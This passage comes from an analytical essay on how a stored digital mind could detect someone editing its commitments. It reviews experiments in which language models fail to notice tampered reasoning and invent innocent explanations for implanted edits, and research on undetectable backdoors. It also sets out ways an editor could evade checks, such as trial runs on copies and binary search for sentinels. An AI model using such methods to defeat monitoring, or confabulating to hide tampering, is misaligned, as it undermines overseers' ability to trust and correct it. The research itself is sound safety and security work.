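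Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model did about as well when they wrongly told it that they had retrained it, so it apparently couldn't tell what kind of change they had made. An alarm that signals only that something has changed might still be enough for the trustee, since her copies could show what the change was. The effect of wording is a bigger difficulty. The model was 84% accurate when a vague question about whether any concept seemed prominent followed meaningless filler text, but only 50.1% accurate, no better than guessing, when it was given a correct description of the procedure and no document. In a larger model, the document that had helped the first one reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. An editor who could choose how the trustee was questioned might therefore keep her alarm from going off without altering the alarm itself.

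### Changed words and changed reasoning

The experiments so far mostly asked models whether someone had interfered with them. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) looked at what models do when nobody asks. While a model answered a simple factual question, a program replaced each "the" in its answer with an odd word such as "scarf" or "canoe". The model then had to continue from the altered text. Cetoli ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 openly available models.

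On average, every model became less certain about what to write after a word was swapped, so the change had some internal effect on all of them. The models remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of replies, depending on the model. But they said that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1% of all replies, and no model did so in more than 1.3% of its replies. Most replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word.

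When models did comment on the odd word, they usually gave an innocent explanation. One said it had been trying to be playful. Another, which had ended an answer with "Rowboat", apologised for the mistake and said what it had meant to write. A third blamed a typing error in the user's question. These explanations are reasonable in a way, since typing errors are much more common than programs that swap words. But because tampering is rare, a mind that always chooses the most likely explanation will hardly ever report it.

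Cetoli's models all fitted on a single graphics card, and he ran them with default settings, which may have kept some from reasoning at length. Three of the 19 models also judged all the replies, including their own. The internal measure also has limits, because an odd word would make the next words harder to predict even for a model that could not detect who had written it.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested whether four large open models could detect changes to the reasoning they write before answering. The questions were difficult ones in science, mathematics and other subjects. The researchers left the reasoning alone half of the time. Otherwise, they made changes such as inserting an irrelevant step, deleting the second half, or substituting another model's reasoning on the same problem. They told the models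 that someone might have changed the reasoning and asked whether anyone had.

The models usually did only a little better than guessing, which would have been right 50% of the time. Even with half of the reasoning missing, they often did no better than chance. In early trials without the warning, they consistently performed at chance, so Napa and colleagues did not pursue that version. A mind that checks itself only when it already suspects something would have the same weakness.

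The models were also about as good at detecting changes to other models' reasoning as changes to their own. They seem to have been looking for anything abnormal in the text rather than comparing it with a memory of what they had thought. This explains why they found an inserted irrelevant step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time when told there was one, but found a deleted or reworded step only a few percent of the time. An editor who replaced the trustee's promise with a well-written alternative would leave nothing abnormal to find. Napa and colleagues could not test the leading commercial models because outsiders can't insert reasoning into them.

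### Defending the edit

In these experiments, the models had at least some unaltered material to use. Ou instead changed a model's internal representation of the request it had received, while leaving the text of the request the same. For example, a model asked for a haiku about a cellphone would behave as though it had been asked for one about a quark.

Ou tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using eight pairs of topics. The correct request was visible to the models throughout. When asked to repeat it word for word, they gave the planted topic in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and topic pair. For the four models whose poems Ou could score reliably, 99% of the poems were about the planted topic.

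Warnings hardly helped. Ou added a vague remark that something was off, an instruction to reread the request, or a statement of what the user had actually asked for. With each warning, the models returned to the true topic alone in only 3% or 4% of cases, though they sometimes wrote about both topics. Ou also had one model verify the request, but it checked the request against its own altered idea of it and recovered the true topic in none of 24 attempts.

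In 29% of the cases with a warning, that model's reasoning included a made-up explanation for the contradiction, such as the user having changed their mind or made a mistake. These explanations became more common as the warnings became more specific, from 8% with the vague remark to 46% with the statement that named the true topic. In the remaining cases, the model simply kept asserting the planted topic. A reader who saw only the reasoning might have thought the model was being careful and considerate.

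Ou found that one of the edited models drew on the words naming the true topic two to three times as strongly as an unedited model would. But when Ou cut off this connection, the edited model wrote about the planted topic exactly as before, so it had been taking in the right information without using it. Showing the trustee her original promise might have as little effect.

Ou attributes the difference from Lindsey's results to what each edit left unaltered. Lindsey added a foreign thought, which the model could compare with the rest of its situation. Ou changed the model's idea of the situation, which left it nothing reliable to compare with. Ou's models were also smaller than Lindsey's best ones and had no special training in reporting their internal states, so stronger models might do better. When Ou instead put the false topic in the written request and gave the same warning, the model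 corrected itself, so it was able to make the comparison when the standard it was comparing with had not been changed.

In three further tests, Ou planted a false instruction about the language or form of the answer, or an instruction not to write a haiku at all. The model defended itself when the next message only asked whether it was sure, but a message stating the true request did restore the right output in all three tests. However, Ou shows only one example of each, all from the same small model, and the model's reasoning still treated the correction as a change of mind by the user. The trustee might likewise keep her promise after such a message without believing that anyone had edited her.

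### A comparison that she cannot explain away

The trustee should therefore not rely on her own judgement, even to decide whether two records in front of her agree. If they differ, she might decide that one was an early draft, or that the families had later released her.

Her checker should instead carry out a fixed comparison, which she settles before any edit. It could work as follows:

1. It runs on a schedule, whether or not she suspects anything.
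2. It compares the 20 exact copies symbol by symbol, and reports a mismatch if any two differ.
3. It puts 20 old cases to her, accepts only yes or no, and reports a mismatch if more than three answers have changed.
4. It saves the result, together with the conflicting versions, before it asks her for any explanation.
5. It saves her explanation separately, and nothing in it can change the result.

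Her explanation may still be useful to whoever investigates, since she may really have agreed on a new promise with the families. But she should record such an agreement when she makes it, by a procedure she has also fixed in advance. If she can cancel an alarm by describing an agreement afterwards, an editor only has to give her a false memory of one.

Some forms of the promise are hard to fit into a fixed comparison. If a rule is stored in several wordings, an edited trustee may too readily accept that two of them mean the same thing. To avoid this, she could turn each rule into questions with definite answers while she still trusts herself, such as "May I release a letter if one family objects?" Remembered episodes are even harder to compare, because she may be able to record the date of a meeting and who was there, but not everything the meeting meant to her.

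The checker also has to test what she does. Comparing copies symbol by symbol can't detect an editor who shows the checker clean copies while something else guides her decisions. Wurster and colleagues' attack did this to programs. A staged request for the archive would help if she couldn't tell it from a real one and the checker recorded whether she released the papers, not what she said. Even then, the editor might alter her to behave properly until one particular person asked.

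A fixed comparison prevents the trustee from explaining away an alarm, but the editor could still rewrite the comparison. If he reads it first, he may not need to rewrite it, because it lists the records he has to make consistent and how many answers can change without setting off an alarm.

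## Hiding copies and sentinels from an editor who can read everything

A full-read editor can learn what the checker looks for, because the checker is in the file he reads. The trustee might still hope that he won't recognise some of her copies and sentinels, or that she can store them in a form that reading doesn't reveal.

### Reading a mind and understanding it

An editor can read every number in a file without knowing what the numbers do. In a mind built like today's language models, a single promise might depend on a large share of the billions of parameters, with each contributing a little and also helping with many other things. An editor could print them all out and find no line about the two families.

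This is the trustee's best case. The editor has to recognise every copy of the promise, because overlooking even one leaves a mismatch. By the earlier calculation, if he recognises each of the 20 copies with probability 0.9, he still leaves a mismatch about 88% of the time. She can't count on his ignorance for long, though, because he can keep a copy of her file until he has better tools for interpreting it, and she won't know when he gets them.

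Her own checker can also reveal the copies to the editor, because it has to reach all 20 of them. He can run a duplicate of her mind through one check and log every part of storage that the checker reads. The log shows him where the copies are, so he doesn't need to understand any of them to find them. Encrypting the copies doesn't prevent this, because the checker has to decrypt them and he can trace it to find the key.

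The checker tests her habits and judgements by staging requests and asking about old cases, and the editor can do the same. He may not even need to find out where her answers come from, because he can retrain her both to release the archive to one particular person and to give the answers the checker expects otherwise. When she defines the check more exactly, she also makes it clearer to him what to preserve.

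An editor who can read everything can usually find any copy or sentinel that the mind's own checker can find, by following the checker. The mind could keep a few copies that the checker doesn't know about, and the editor couldn't find those this way, but the checker couldn't compare them either. The mind might come across one by chance, as a person might find a note in the margin of an old letter, but by then it might explain the note away.

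### A skill that people cannot describe

People can use some knowledge that they can't report, such as how to ride a bicycle. In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues (2012) used this to teach people a password that nobody could force them to reveal. The people played a computer game in which circles fell down six columns, and they had to press the right key as each circle reached the bottom. The game adjusted its speed so that players hit about 70% of the circles.

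Five sixths of the circles followed a secret sequence of 30 keys, which repeated with random keys in between. Each sequence contained every ordered pair of different keys exactly once, so players couldn't benefit from noticing common keys or pairs and had to learn groups of three or more. There are about 248 billion such sequences. Training took 30 to 45 minutes and 3,780 circles.

To test whether someone knew the password, the researchers mixed the secret sequence with two unfamiliar ones and compared the player's scores. The 35 players averaged 79.2% on the secret sequence and 70.6% on the others, and the difference was statistically reliable for 25 of them individually. Asked to rate how familiar several sequences looked on a scale from 0 to 10, players gave their own an average of 6.5 and the others 5.15. Those who found their sequence more familiar were not noticeably better at playing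 it. One player had spotted two short patterns but wrote that "Most of the time my fingers moved by themselves".

The skill lasted fairly well. After a week, 15 of 32 people still showed it reliably, and after two weeks 49 of 80 did, on a test twice as long.

A sequence like this has some advantages as a sentinel, because the trustee couldn't reveal it in conversation and would have no reason to revise it. But it would also cause false alarms, since 10 of the 35 people failed to show it reliably just after training.

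Bojinov and colleagues worried about a captor who questions people or makes them play the game, and who would have to try sequences one at a time. They assume he can run 100,000 tests per captive, about a year of nonstop testing, and point out that so much play might erase the sequence he is looking for. They put his chance of finding a sequence from 100 captives at about 1 in 65,000, but their own figures give about 1 in 25,000, which is still small.

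They also tested whether a captor could piece the sequence together by finding which three-key fragments a person plays best. Any one sequence contains 30 of the 150 possible fragments. The 34 people tested scored 73.9% on fragments from their own sequence and 73.2% on the others, which is not a reliable difference. The later version of *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* reports that the learning does begin to show in four-key fragments, of which there are 750.

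These limits assume a captive with one body who lives in real time. An editor could start a fresh copy of the trustee for every test, so testing would never wear out the sequence. He could also run thousands of copies at once, which would make working through 750 fragments a small job.

An editor who understood her brain well enough could skip the game. She can't tell him the sequence because she has no conscious access to it, but the connections that make up the skill are still in the file, where he could read them. The tester also needs the sequence to run the test. In the experiments a server held it, but if the trustee's own checker held it, the editor could read it there.

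### Behaviour that no inspection can find

Cryptography can hide something without relying on the reader's lack of understanding. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a program for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor that lets anyone with the secret key get an application approved by altering it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in some circumstances the bank has no practical way to discover the backdoor.

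Their guarantee depends on what the bank can inspect:

- If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, the company can put a backdoor in any model. The bank can't feasibly find even one application that the original and the altered model would treat differently. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- If the bank can also read every weight and all the training data, the proof covers two simple kinds of model. One learns from random Fourier features, which are randomly chosen wave patterns, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer and random weights. For these, no efficient method can tell a model with a backdoor from a clean one. The first case assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. The second assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points that someone has hidden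 in a random network.

Only the proof for a bank that can read the weights would help against an editor who can read everything, and the two kinds of model it covers are nothing like a mind or a large language model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the same is possible with other popular training methods.

Suppose the trustee could hide a copy of her promise so that she would recite it on hearing a secret phrase, and an editor who read all her weights couldn't tell that the copy existed. The checker would still need the phrase to test the copy. If the phrase were anywhere in her mind, the editor could read it there and the mathematics would no longer protect her, so someone else would have to keep the phrase.

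Such a hidden behaviour would also work better as a copy than as a sentinel, because a copy needs to survive an edit, while a sentinel that survived retraining would not reveal that the retraining had happened. Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors based on digital signatures can survive further training of the model. They don't know how far backdoors that resist full inspection can be made to persist in the same way.

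### Sentinels learned from examples

The trustee might prefer to learn a hidden behaviour by practice, as the people in the game did. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this gives up the cryptographic protection. In the paper, a secret rule decides which inputs set off a behaviour, and a model learns the rule only from examples labelled "yes" or "no".

If training teaches a model a rule, anyone who knows the training procedure and has as many examples can run it again and obtain the rule. So training can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. A secret key doesn't change this, because the key affects the model only through the labels.

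Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form that differed in their secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the planter's success and the inspector's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When recovering the key was a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. He found no backdoor that worked for the planter and that the inspector couldn't reconstruct.

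In the trustee's case, she is the planter and the editor is the inspector. Suppose she chooses between two polite greetings by a secret rule about the recipient's name, and learns the rule by practising on 5,000 names. The editor could have a copy of her write 5,000 letters, learn the rule from those examples, and then repair every greeting that his edit had disturbed.

The editor would have more trouble with a behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase. Kaneko assumes that the inspector already has representative examples, and acknowledges that reading the weights doesn't by itself supply them. Choosing each greeting by coin toss would also leave the editor no rule to learn, but the checker would then need a list of the right greetings, which the editor could read.

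Kaneko's argument does not apply to the backdoors that stay hidden under full inspection, because the planter interferes with the random numbers used in training instead of relying on labels. The trustee would therefore need someone to build the hidden behaviour into her, and could not acquire it just by practising.

### Removing what he cannot find

An editor can sometimes remove a hidden behaviour without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

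They illustrate the idea with a program P that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking P for x + y directly, the user picks a random number u and asks for three other results:

1. x + u;
2. y − u;
3. the sum of those two answers, which should be x + y.

For example, to add 40 and 7 modulo 101, the user might draw u = 60. The first answer should be 100, the second 48, and the third, their sum, 47 (148 modulo 101). All three are right about 61% of the time (0.85^3), so the user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result. Even if P always gets 40 + 7 wrong, the user will almost certainly obtain 47, without learning that P had a fault there.

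The same approach can remove a backdoor when the correct answers have enough mathematical structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two kinds of functions. If the correct answers are close to what they call a Fourier-heavy function, the method can produce a whole clean model. This class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. If the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, the method can compute a clean answer for one input at a time, which takes less work.

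These conditions restrict the task but not the model, which can be of any kind and arbitrarily malicious. The method never looks at the model's weights. But some condition on the task is unavoidable, and nobody has shown that a mind's behaviour meets one. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods might one day work on real systems.

If they did, the trustee's editor would get less from them than it first seems. Removing everything unusual about her would also remove her sentinels, and a checker looking for them would raise the alarm. The method would help him most against a hidden copy that no checker was looking for, such as a phrase that would one day bring back her old promise.

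### Trying out edits on a copy

An editor who can copy the trustee doesn't have to get his edit right the first time. He can proceed by trial runs:

1. He copies her whole mind, including the checker.
2. He edits the copy.
3. He runs the copy in private, asks it for the archive, and lets the checker do its work.
4. If the copy refuses or the alarm goes off, he discards it, adjusts the edit, and starts again from a fresh copy.
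5. When a copy hands over the archive and passes the check, he makes the same edit to the original.

The trustee never experiences the failed attempts. The narrow and broad tools described earlier each had about a 12% chance of escaping detection by her copies and sentinels together. If the attempts are independent, an editor who makes 20 of them has a probability of 1 − 0.88^20, or about 92%, of finding at least one that passes. With 50 attempts, the probability is 99.8%.

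He can do better still by learning from each alarm. Suppose the trustee has a million beliefs, 200 of them sentinels, and he can alter any group he likes. He alters half of the beliefs in a copy and sees whether the alarm goes off. If it does, he alters half of that group in a fresh copy, and so on. Since 2^20 is about a million, he can find one sentinel in about 20 trials and all 200 in roughly 4,000. At a minute per trial, that would take less than three days. He only needs to know whether the alarm went off, even if he doesn't understand the sentinels. Finding 2,000 sentinels would take about ten times as many trials, which he could run on several machines.

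### Self-destruction after a failed attempt

Coding theorists have studied attackers who can tamper with the same record repeatedly. The original non-malleable codes protect against a single attempt. *Information Theoretic Continuously Non-Malleable Codes in the Constant Split-State Model* (Döttling, Nielsen and Obremski, 2017) explains why unlimited attempts are damaging. The attacker sets the first bit of the record to 0. If the record still decodes, the bit was probably 0 already, and if he gets an error, it was 1. He repeats this for each remaining bit, using a fresh copy each time. He can recover a 20-bit record in 20 attempts and then decode the message.

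*Continuous Non-malleable Codes* (2014) deals with this by having the device self-destruct the first time decoding fails. The attacker can still guess one bit at a time, but each guess has an even chance of destroying the device and ending the attack. His chance of making all 20 guesses without an error is about one in a million.

Döttling and colleagues built a code that relies on self-destruction and remains secure however much computing power the attacker has. It divides the record into as many as 188 parts, and the attacker must alter each part without seeing the others. The researchers expect that about 34 parts would be enough. They prove that the attacker can't learn much without a matching risk of triggering the self-destruction. In one case they analyse, an attempt to learn k bits succeeds with probability at most 2^(−k/2), so an attempt to learn 20 bits at once would succeed at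 most about one time in a thousand.

Their proof even lets the editor start each attempt from the original record, which sounds like the trustee's situation, but it also assumes that a single failure ends his access for good. This is reasonable for a chip that can burn out its own circuits. But if the trustee's mind erases itself when a check fails, it erases only the copy in that trial. The editor can load another copy and continue, so self-destruction doesn't limit his attempts as it was supposed to. To stop him, the failure would have to leave a mark on something he could neither copy nor reset.

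Self-destruction would also be a bad policy for the trustee. On the earlier assumption about ordinary learning, at least one of her 200 sentinels changes in about 18% of months without any tampering. If she erased herself at the first changed sentinel, she would have about a 91% chance of doing so within a year, so an editor who wanted to be rid of her could simply wait.

### Alarms that a trial run does not set off

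The trustee's simplest way to keep an alarm silent during a trial is to delay it. If the checker waits a year before reporting, a short trial will miss the report. But an editor who can run an emulation a thousand times faster than real time can simulate a year in under nine hours, and he can also change the date that the copy sees.

Random checks are not much better. Suppose an edit disturbs one of the 200 sentinels and each check inspects ten chosen at random. A single check has a 5% chance of detecting the change, so the editor learns little if it finds nothing. But if he runs 100 checks, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will detect the change, and he can then repair the sentinel.

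She could instead try to detect the trial. A copy that knew it was in a trial could keep quiet, pass the check, and leave the original to raise the alarm. But the copy starts from the same stored state as the original, so it can recognize a trial only from outside input, and the editor can supply whatever input the original would have received. He can also read any instruction to keep quiet during a trial.

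A trial run can't trigger an alarm that depends on something the editor can't copy or imitate. For example, the trustee's sentinels might be the greetings in her letters, with no record in her mind of which greetings are right. In a trial, her edited copy would write the letters without any sign of trouble, because only a correspondent outside the trial, with a list of the right greetings, would notice that some were wrong.

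### Replacing the whole mind

All of this assumes the editor wants to keep most of the trustee. If he replaces her entire mind, he can't overlook an old copy, and the impossibility proof for overwriting applies to everything she has stored.

The easiest replacement for the editor to use is an old backup of her. A backup made before she gave her word contains no promise to contradict, and its sentinels match the record from that date, which the backup also contains. She would wake up as her earlier self, with several years missing. If the editor also supplied a false date or a story about a hardware failure, she would have no reason to suspect him. Everything in the backup would be genuine, but she would not yet have promised the families anything, and she might agree to give him the archive.

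He could also train a new mind to imitate her, then protect it as she once protected herself, with 20 matching copies of the promise he prefers and 200 new sentinels. The checker would work perfectly and find nothing wrong. The whole-model method of Goldwasser and colleagues resembles this in a milder form, because it produces a new model that keeps the old one's competence but is nearly independent of anything hidden in the old one.

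An imitation of the trustee is hard to get right, because other people remember things about her that the editor may not know. Her sister might mention a holiday that the imitation doesn't remember. The sister would be the one to notice, because nobody inside the new mind was there before the change.

### Sentinels that nobody can copy

An editor needs copies of the trustee for trial runs, but no device can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If the trustee kept some sentinels as quantum states, the editor's trial copies of her would be incomplete. The mathematical work closest to this idea, on quantum tamper detection, is on a somewhat different problem.

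In the version of their paper published in 2023, Boddu and Kapshikar consider an editor who can apply only unitary operations, which are reversible, to a stored quantum record and so cannot overwrite it. They proved that a tamper-detecting code exists for any family of fewer than 2^(2^(αn)) such operations, provided that none is too close to doing nothing. Here n is the number of qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, and α is a constant below 1/6.

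Broadbent and colleagues extended this in 2025 to operations of every kind and raised the limit on α to 1/2. For general families, they still require that no operation comes too close to doing nothing or to overwriting. They treat overwriting separately, and there quantum records can do something that ordinary ones can't. One of their codes is simple enough to follow:

1. Take a value of, say, 10 bits and add 40 zeros.
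2. Apply to each of the 50 qubits an operation called a Hadamard transform, which turns a definite 0 or 1 into an equal mixture of the two possibilities.
3. To check the record, reverse the operation and measure the 40 added qubits. If any of them is not 0, report tampering.

Suppose an editor overwrites the record with an ordinary string of 50 zeros and ones. Reversing the operation turns each bit into an equal mixture of 0 and 1, so each of the 40 added qubits has an even chance of coming out as 0. The probability that all 40 do is 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. The quantum code therefore almost always rejects an ordinary string, whichever one the editor writes. An ordinary code can reject only strings that aren't valid records, so an editor who knows the code can write one that it accepts.

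This protection assumes that the editor writes ordinary bits. An editor who has a quantum computer and knows the code can prepare a valid quantum record of the value he wants and swap it in. Broadbent and colleagues can also detect swaps where the replacement is a quantum state, but only if the designer fixes the list of possible replacements before choosing the code, as with ordinary tamper detection.

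Their other assumptions are also demanding. The general proof uses a randomly chosen code that nobody knows how to run efficiently. The editor gets only one attempt, chosen in advance. In 2025 they conjectured but could not prove that quantum codes meet the relaxed standard against every family within the size limit. Their 2026 result covers families that are small enough.

These codes also don't stop the editor from copying the record. Broadbent and colleagues list resistance to cloning as an open question. The ban on copying applies only to unknown states, and in their scheme anyone who knows the code can perfectly distinguish the records of different values. An editor with the right equipment could decode the value and prepare as many fresh records as he needed for his trials.

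To benefit from the ban, the trustee would need states that he couldn't identify. Someone could prepare each of 200 qubits in one of two incompatible ways, chosen at random, and keep a list of the choices. An editor who measured the qubits to copy them would choose the wrong kind of measurement half the time. Each qubit he measured and replaced would later pass a test against the list with probability 3/4, so all 200 would pass with a probability of about 1 in 10^25.

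But testing the qubits requires the list. If the list is in the trustee's mind, he can read it and make perfect replacements. If the list is kept elsewhere, he can leave the qubits alone and edit the ordinary file that contains her promise. The qubits would still pass every test, because changing the file doesn't disturb them.

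## Keeping part of the check outside the mind

An editor with full access to the trustee's file can rewrite anything in it, but he probably can't rewrite last year's newspapers. If the trustee had printed something there that depended on her promise, he couldn't alter it to match his edit. It would be an outside record, meaning a key, fingerprint or copy kept where the editor can't change it.

### A fingerprint in the newspaper

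The simplest outside record is a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits long. The same data always produce the same string, and nobody can feasibly find different data that produce it too. If the trustee publishes the fingerprint of her written promise, anyone who later sees the text she holds can compute its fingerprint and compare the two. They will differ if the editor has changed even one word. The proof that no code can detect overwriting doesn't apply here, because the editor can't overwrite the published string.

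A match shows only that the text she checked is the one she fingerprinted. An editor who lets inspectors read a clean copy, as in Wurster and colleagues' attack, will still produce a match.

If the fingerprints differ, the published one can't restore the promise, because nobody can work backwards from it to the text. It can only confirm whether a candidate text is exact, such as a quotation of the promise in an old letter that one of the families finds. Strangers can test guesses in the same way, so if the promise is private, she should add a long random number to the text before fingerprinting it, and keep the number with the text.

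Exact fingerprints suit records that never change, because correcting a spelling mistake alters the fingerprint as thoroughly as deleting the promise would. They work badly for her judgements on cases, since she sometimes answers an old case differently when nobody has edited her. A single fingerprint of all 20 answers doesn't show how many have changed, so the checker could no longer allow for this. She could instead publish a separate fingerprint for each answer, and the checker could count the mismatches. Each fingerprint would include a different random number so that nobody could identify the answer by trying "yes" and "no".

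If she may legitimately revise a promise, one fingerprint is not enough, because somebody has to be able to see which version she held on which day.

### A new key every day

Computer logs raise the same problem, because an intruder usually wants to delete the entries that show how he got in. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, and Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, addressed it with secret keys that keep changing. In a version of Schneier and Kelsey's scheme for the trustee, she makes one entry a day:

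1. On day 1, she chooses a random key K₁ and gives a copy to a guardian, a person or institution outside her mind that will verify her records.
2. Each evening, she writes down her promise as it stands, Pⱼ, and computes a running fingerprint Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, Pⱼ), which depends on every entry so far.
3. She computes a seal Zⱼ = MAC(Kⱼ, Yⱼ). A MAC is a keyed checksum that nobody can produce without the key.
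4. She computes the next day's key, Kⱼ₊₁ = H(Kⱼ), and erases Kⱼ.

The hash function H is easy to compute forwards but not backwards. An editor who breaks in on day 100 finds K₁₀₀, so he can compute the later keys and forge the later seals. But he can't recover the keys for days 1 to 99, so he can't reseal those entries if he changes them. The guardian can derive every key from K₁ and verify the whole series.

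If the editor removes the promise on day 100, the old entries still show that she held it on day 99, and he can't alter them without breaking their seals. But he can disguise the date of the edit by continuing to log the old promise until day 160 and then logging a thoughtful change of heart. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an attacker could record a phony attack hours after the real one, and that nobody can protect entries written after he takes control.

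He can also discard the whole series. He picks a new starting key, writes a hundred days of entries in which she never made the promise, seals them, and edits her memory so that she remembers the new key as the original. All the seals then pass when she checks them, but fail when the guardian checks them with the real K₁.

### How an editor can get round the seals

The scheme works only if the old keys are really gone. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine can erase them irretrievably, but people make backups of a stored mind. A backup from day 40 contains K₄₀, and an editor who finds it can forge every seal from that day on. The mind's backups would have to leave out the key.

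Ma and Tsudik describe two attacks on both schemes in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. In the first, the intruder deletes the latest entries, and a verifier who doesn't know how many entries to expect won't notice. Making entries at a fixed rate would prevent this, but most computer logs record events as they happen. The trustee does make her entries daily, so her guardian should have 100 seals at the end of day 100.

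The other attack works against an inspector who asks the guardian to verify only the most recent seal. The editor changes the entries that the guardian has not yet collected, recomputes the running fingerprints, and uses the current key to make a valid latest seal. The earlier seals no longer match their entries, but nobody checks them. The guardian can prevent this by verifying every seal. Ma and Tsudik prefer to combine all the seals into one and erase the originals, so that changing any past entry makes the combined seal invalid.

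The trustee could send each entry to the guardian as soon as she has written it, which would leave the editor less to tamper with. Schneier and Kelsey recommend this for a machine with a constant, reliable connection to a trusted one, and they offer sealing for machines that are often disconnected. They also mention simpler methods, such as reading a shortened fingerprint of about 20 digits over the telephone, or attaching a printer to the computer, since an intruder on the network can't erase paper.

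Outside records can also reveal that somebody has replaced the trustee with an old backup, which she could not detect from inside. If the editor wakes a version of her from before the promise, the guardian will not receive the expected seal for day 3,000. If the editor also gives the old version the current key, the seals will continue without a gap, but the guardian's records will describe a promise she has never heard of.

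The guardian has to be trustworthy, because anyone who holds K₁ can forge the entire series. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography so that people can verify a log's seals without being able to forge them.

### A server that knows one number

A guardian can be useful even if it stores little information. *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) describes a way to detect when a thief has stolen a website's file of scrambled passwords and unscrambled them. For each user, the website stores 20 possible passwords, only one of which is real. A separate server, the honeychecker, stores only the real password's position in the list, say 13. When somebody logs in with one of the 20, the website sends that password's position to the honeychecker, which raises an alarm if it doesn't match the stored one. A thief who can't tell the 20 apart and picks one to log in with has a 95%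 chance of setting off the alarm.

The honeychecker accepts only two commands, one to set a position and one to check it, so it should be fairly easy to secure. Someone who steals its data gets a list of small numbers that can't be used alone to log in as anybody. Juels and Rivest suggest having different people run the two machines, or using different operating systems, so that one break-in is less likely to compromise both. The honeychecker can also send a silent alarm to an administrator and let the login go ahead, so that the thief doesn't learn he has been detected.

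The trustee can't protect a promise just by storing it among 20 and having a server record which is real. That works for passwords because the owner remembers hers, away from the website. But if the trustee knows which promise to keep, an editor who can read the trustee's whole mind can find that out too.

She could let the server keep a different secret, namely which of her habits are sentinels. Suppose the server records the state of 200 of her 4,000 small habits, chosen at random, and tells nobody which. An edit disturbs 40 of the 4,000. By comparing her with a copy he made earlier, the editor manages to repair 30. The chance that at least one of the other 10 is on the server's list is

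1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

If the person tampering with her mind had the server's list of habits to check, he would expect to find only about two of the disturbed habits on it, and could repair those first. He can't get the list from trial runs on a copy of her mind, because the copy doesn't include the server. The server's questions must not reveal the list either, so it should also ask about many habits it doesn't check, or read her ordinary letters instead.

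Juels and Rivest assume that the thief doesn't stay in the system. An intruder who stays may be able to alter the login routine or the routine for changing passwords. The trustee has the same weakness. She must be able to tell the server when a habit has changed for good reasons, and an editor who controls her can send that message for her.

### Splitting a secret among guardians

A single guardian might lose the starting key, sell it, or work for the editor. Schneier and Kelsey suggest dividing the key among several machines so that any large enough group of them can recover it. This form of secret sharing works even if some pieces are lost, unlike the scheme described earlier, which needed all 20 pieces.

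A small example uses a straight line, again with arithmetic modulo 101. Let the secret be 42. The trustee picks a random slope, 17, and gives each of three guardians one point on the line y = 42 + 17x:

- the first guardian gets 59 (x = 1);
- the second gets 76 (x = 2);
- the third gets 93 (x = 3).

Any two guardians can find the line. The first and second, for example, subtract 59 from 76 to get the slope, 17, then subtract 17 from 59 to get the secret, 42. One guardian alone learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret from 0 to 100 there is exactly one slope that would have given him the same number. With a curve of higher degree, more guardians are needed to recover the secret.

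Suppose there are five guardians, any three of whom can recover the key, and the editor can corrupt each with probability 0.1. He then gets the key about 0.9% of the time, by the same calculation as for a majority vote among five copies. This again assumes independence, which fails if, for example, the guardians all rent storage from one company, because he then needs to break into only one place.

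Distance between guardians also keeps the parts of a two-part code separate, as the code requires, provided the parts are never combined on a machine the editor controls. But the guardians have to combine their pieces of the key to verify a seal, and whoever controls the machine they use can copy the whole key.

### The compiler that altered itself

An outside checker is of little use if the editor has already got into the tools that built it. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, gave the best-known example. It concerns a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into binary code that a machine can run. Thompson altered a compiler in two ways:

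- When it translated the program that handles logins, it added a rule accepting a password that he knew.
- When it translated its own source code, it put both alterations into the new compiler.

He could then remove all trace of this from the source code, so anyone who read it would find nothing wrong. Rebuilding the compiler from that clean source would produce the altered one again, because the altered compiler did the rebuilding. According to *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, a post on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, the victims of Thompson's demonstration missed the change even when they examined the binary, because the compiler had also rigged the tool they used to examine it.

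The same problem could affect the trustee. If she suspects her checker and writes a new one from the published design, she writes it with her edited mind. An editor who expected this could have altered her so that she always makes the same mistake, one that hides the edit.

Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how to catch such a compiler with the help of a second one:

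1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second, trusted compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the outcome with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

The program from step 1 won't match the suspect, since two compilers rarely choose the same instructions for a task. But it should do what the source code prescribes, so in step 2 it should produce exactly what an honest version of the suspect would. Wheeler (2009) concludes in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)* that if this output is identical to the suspect's binary, the source code accurately represents the suspect, and people can again check the compiler by reading its source. He lists demonstrations on three compilers, including the widely used GCC.

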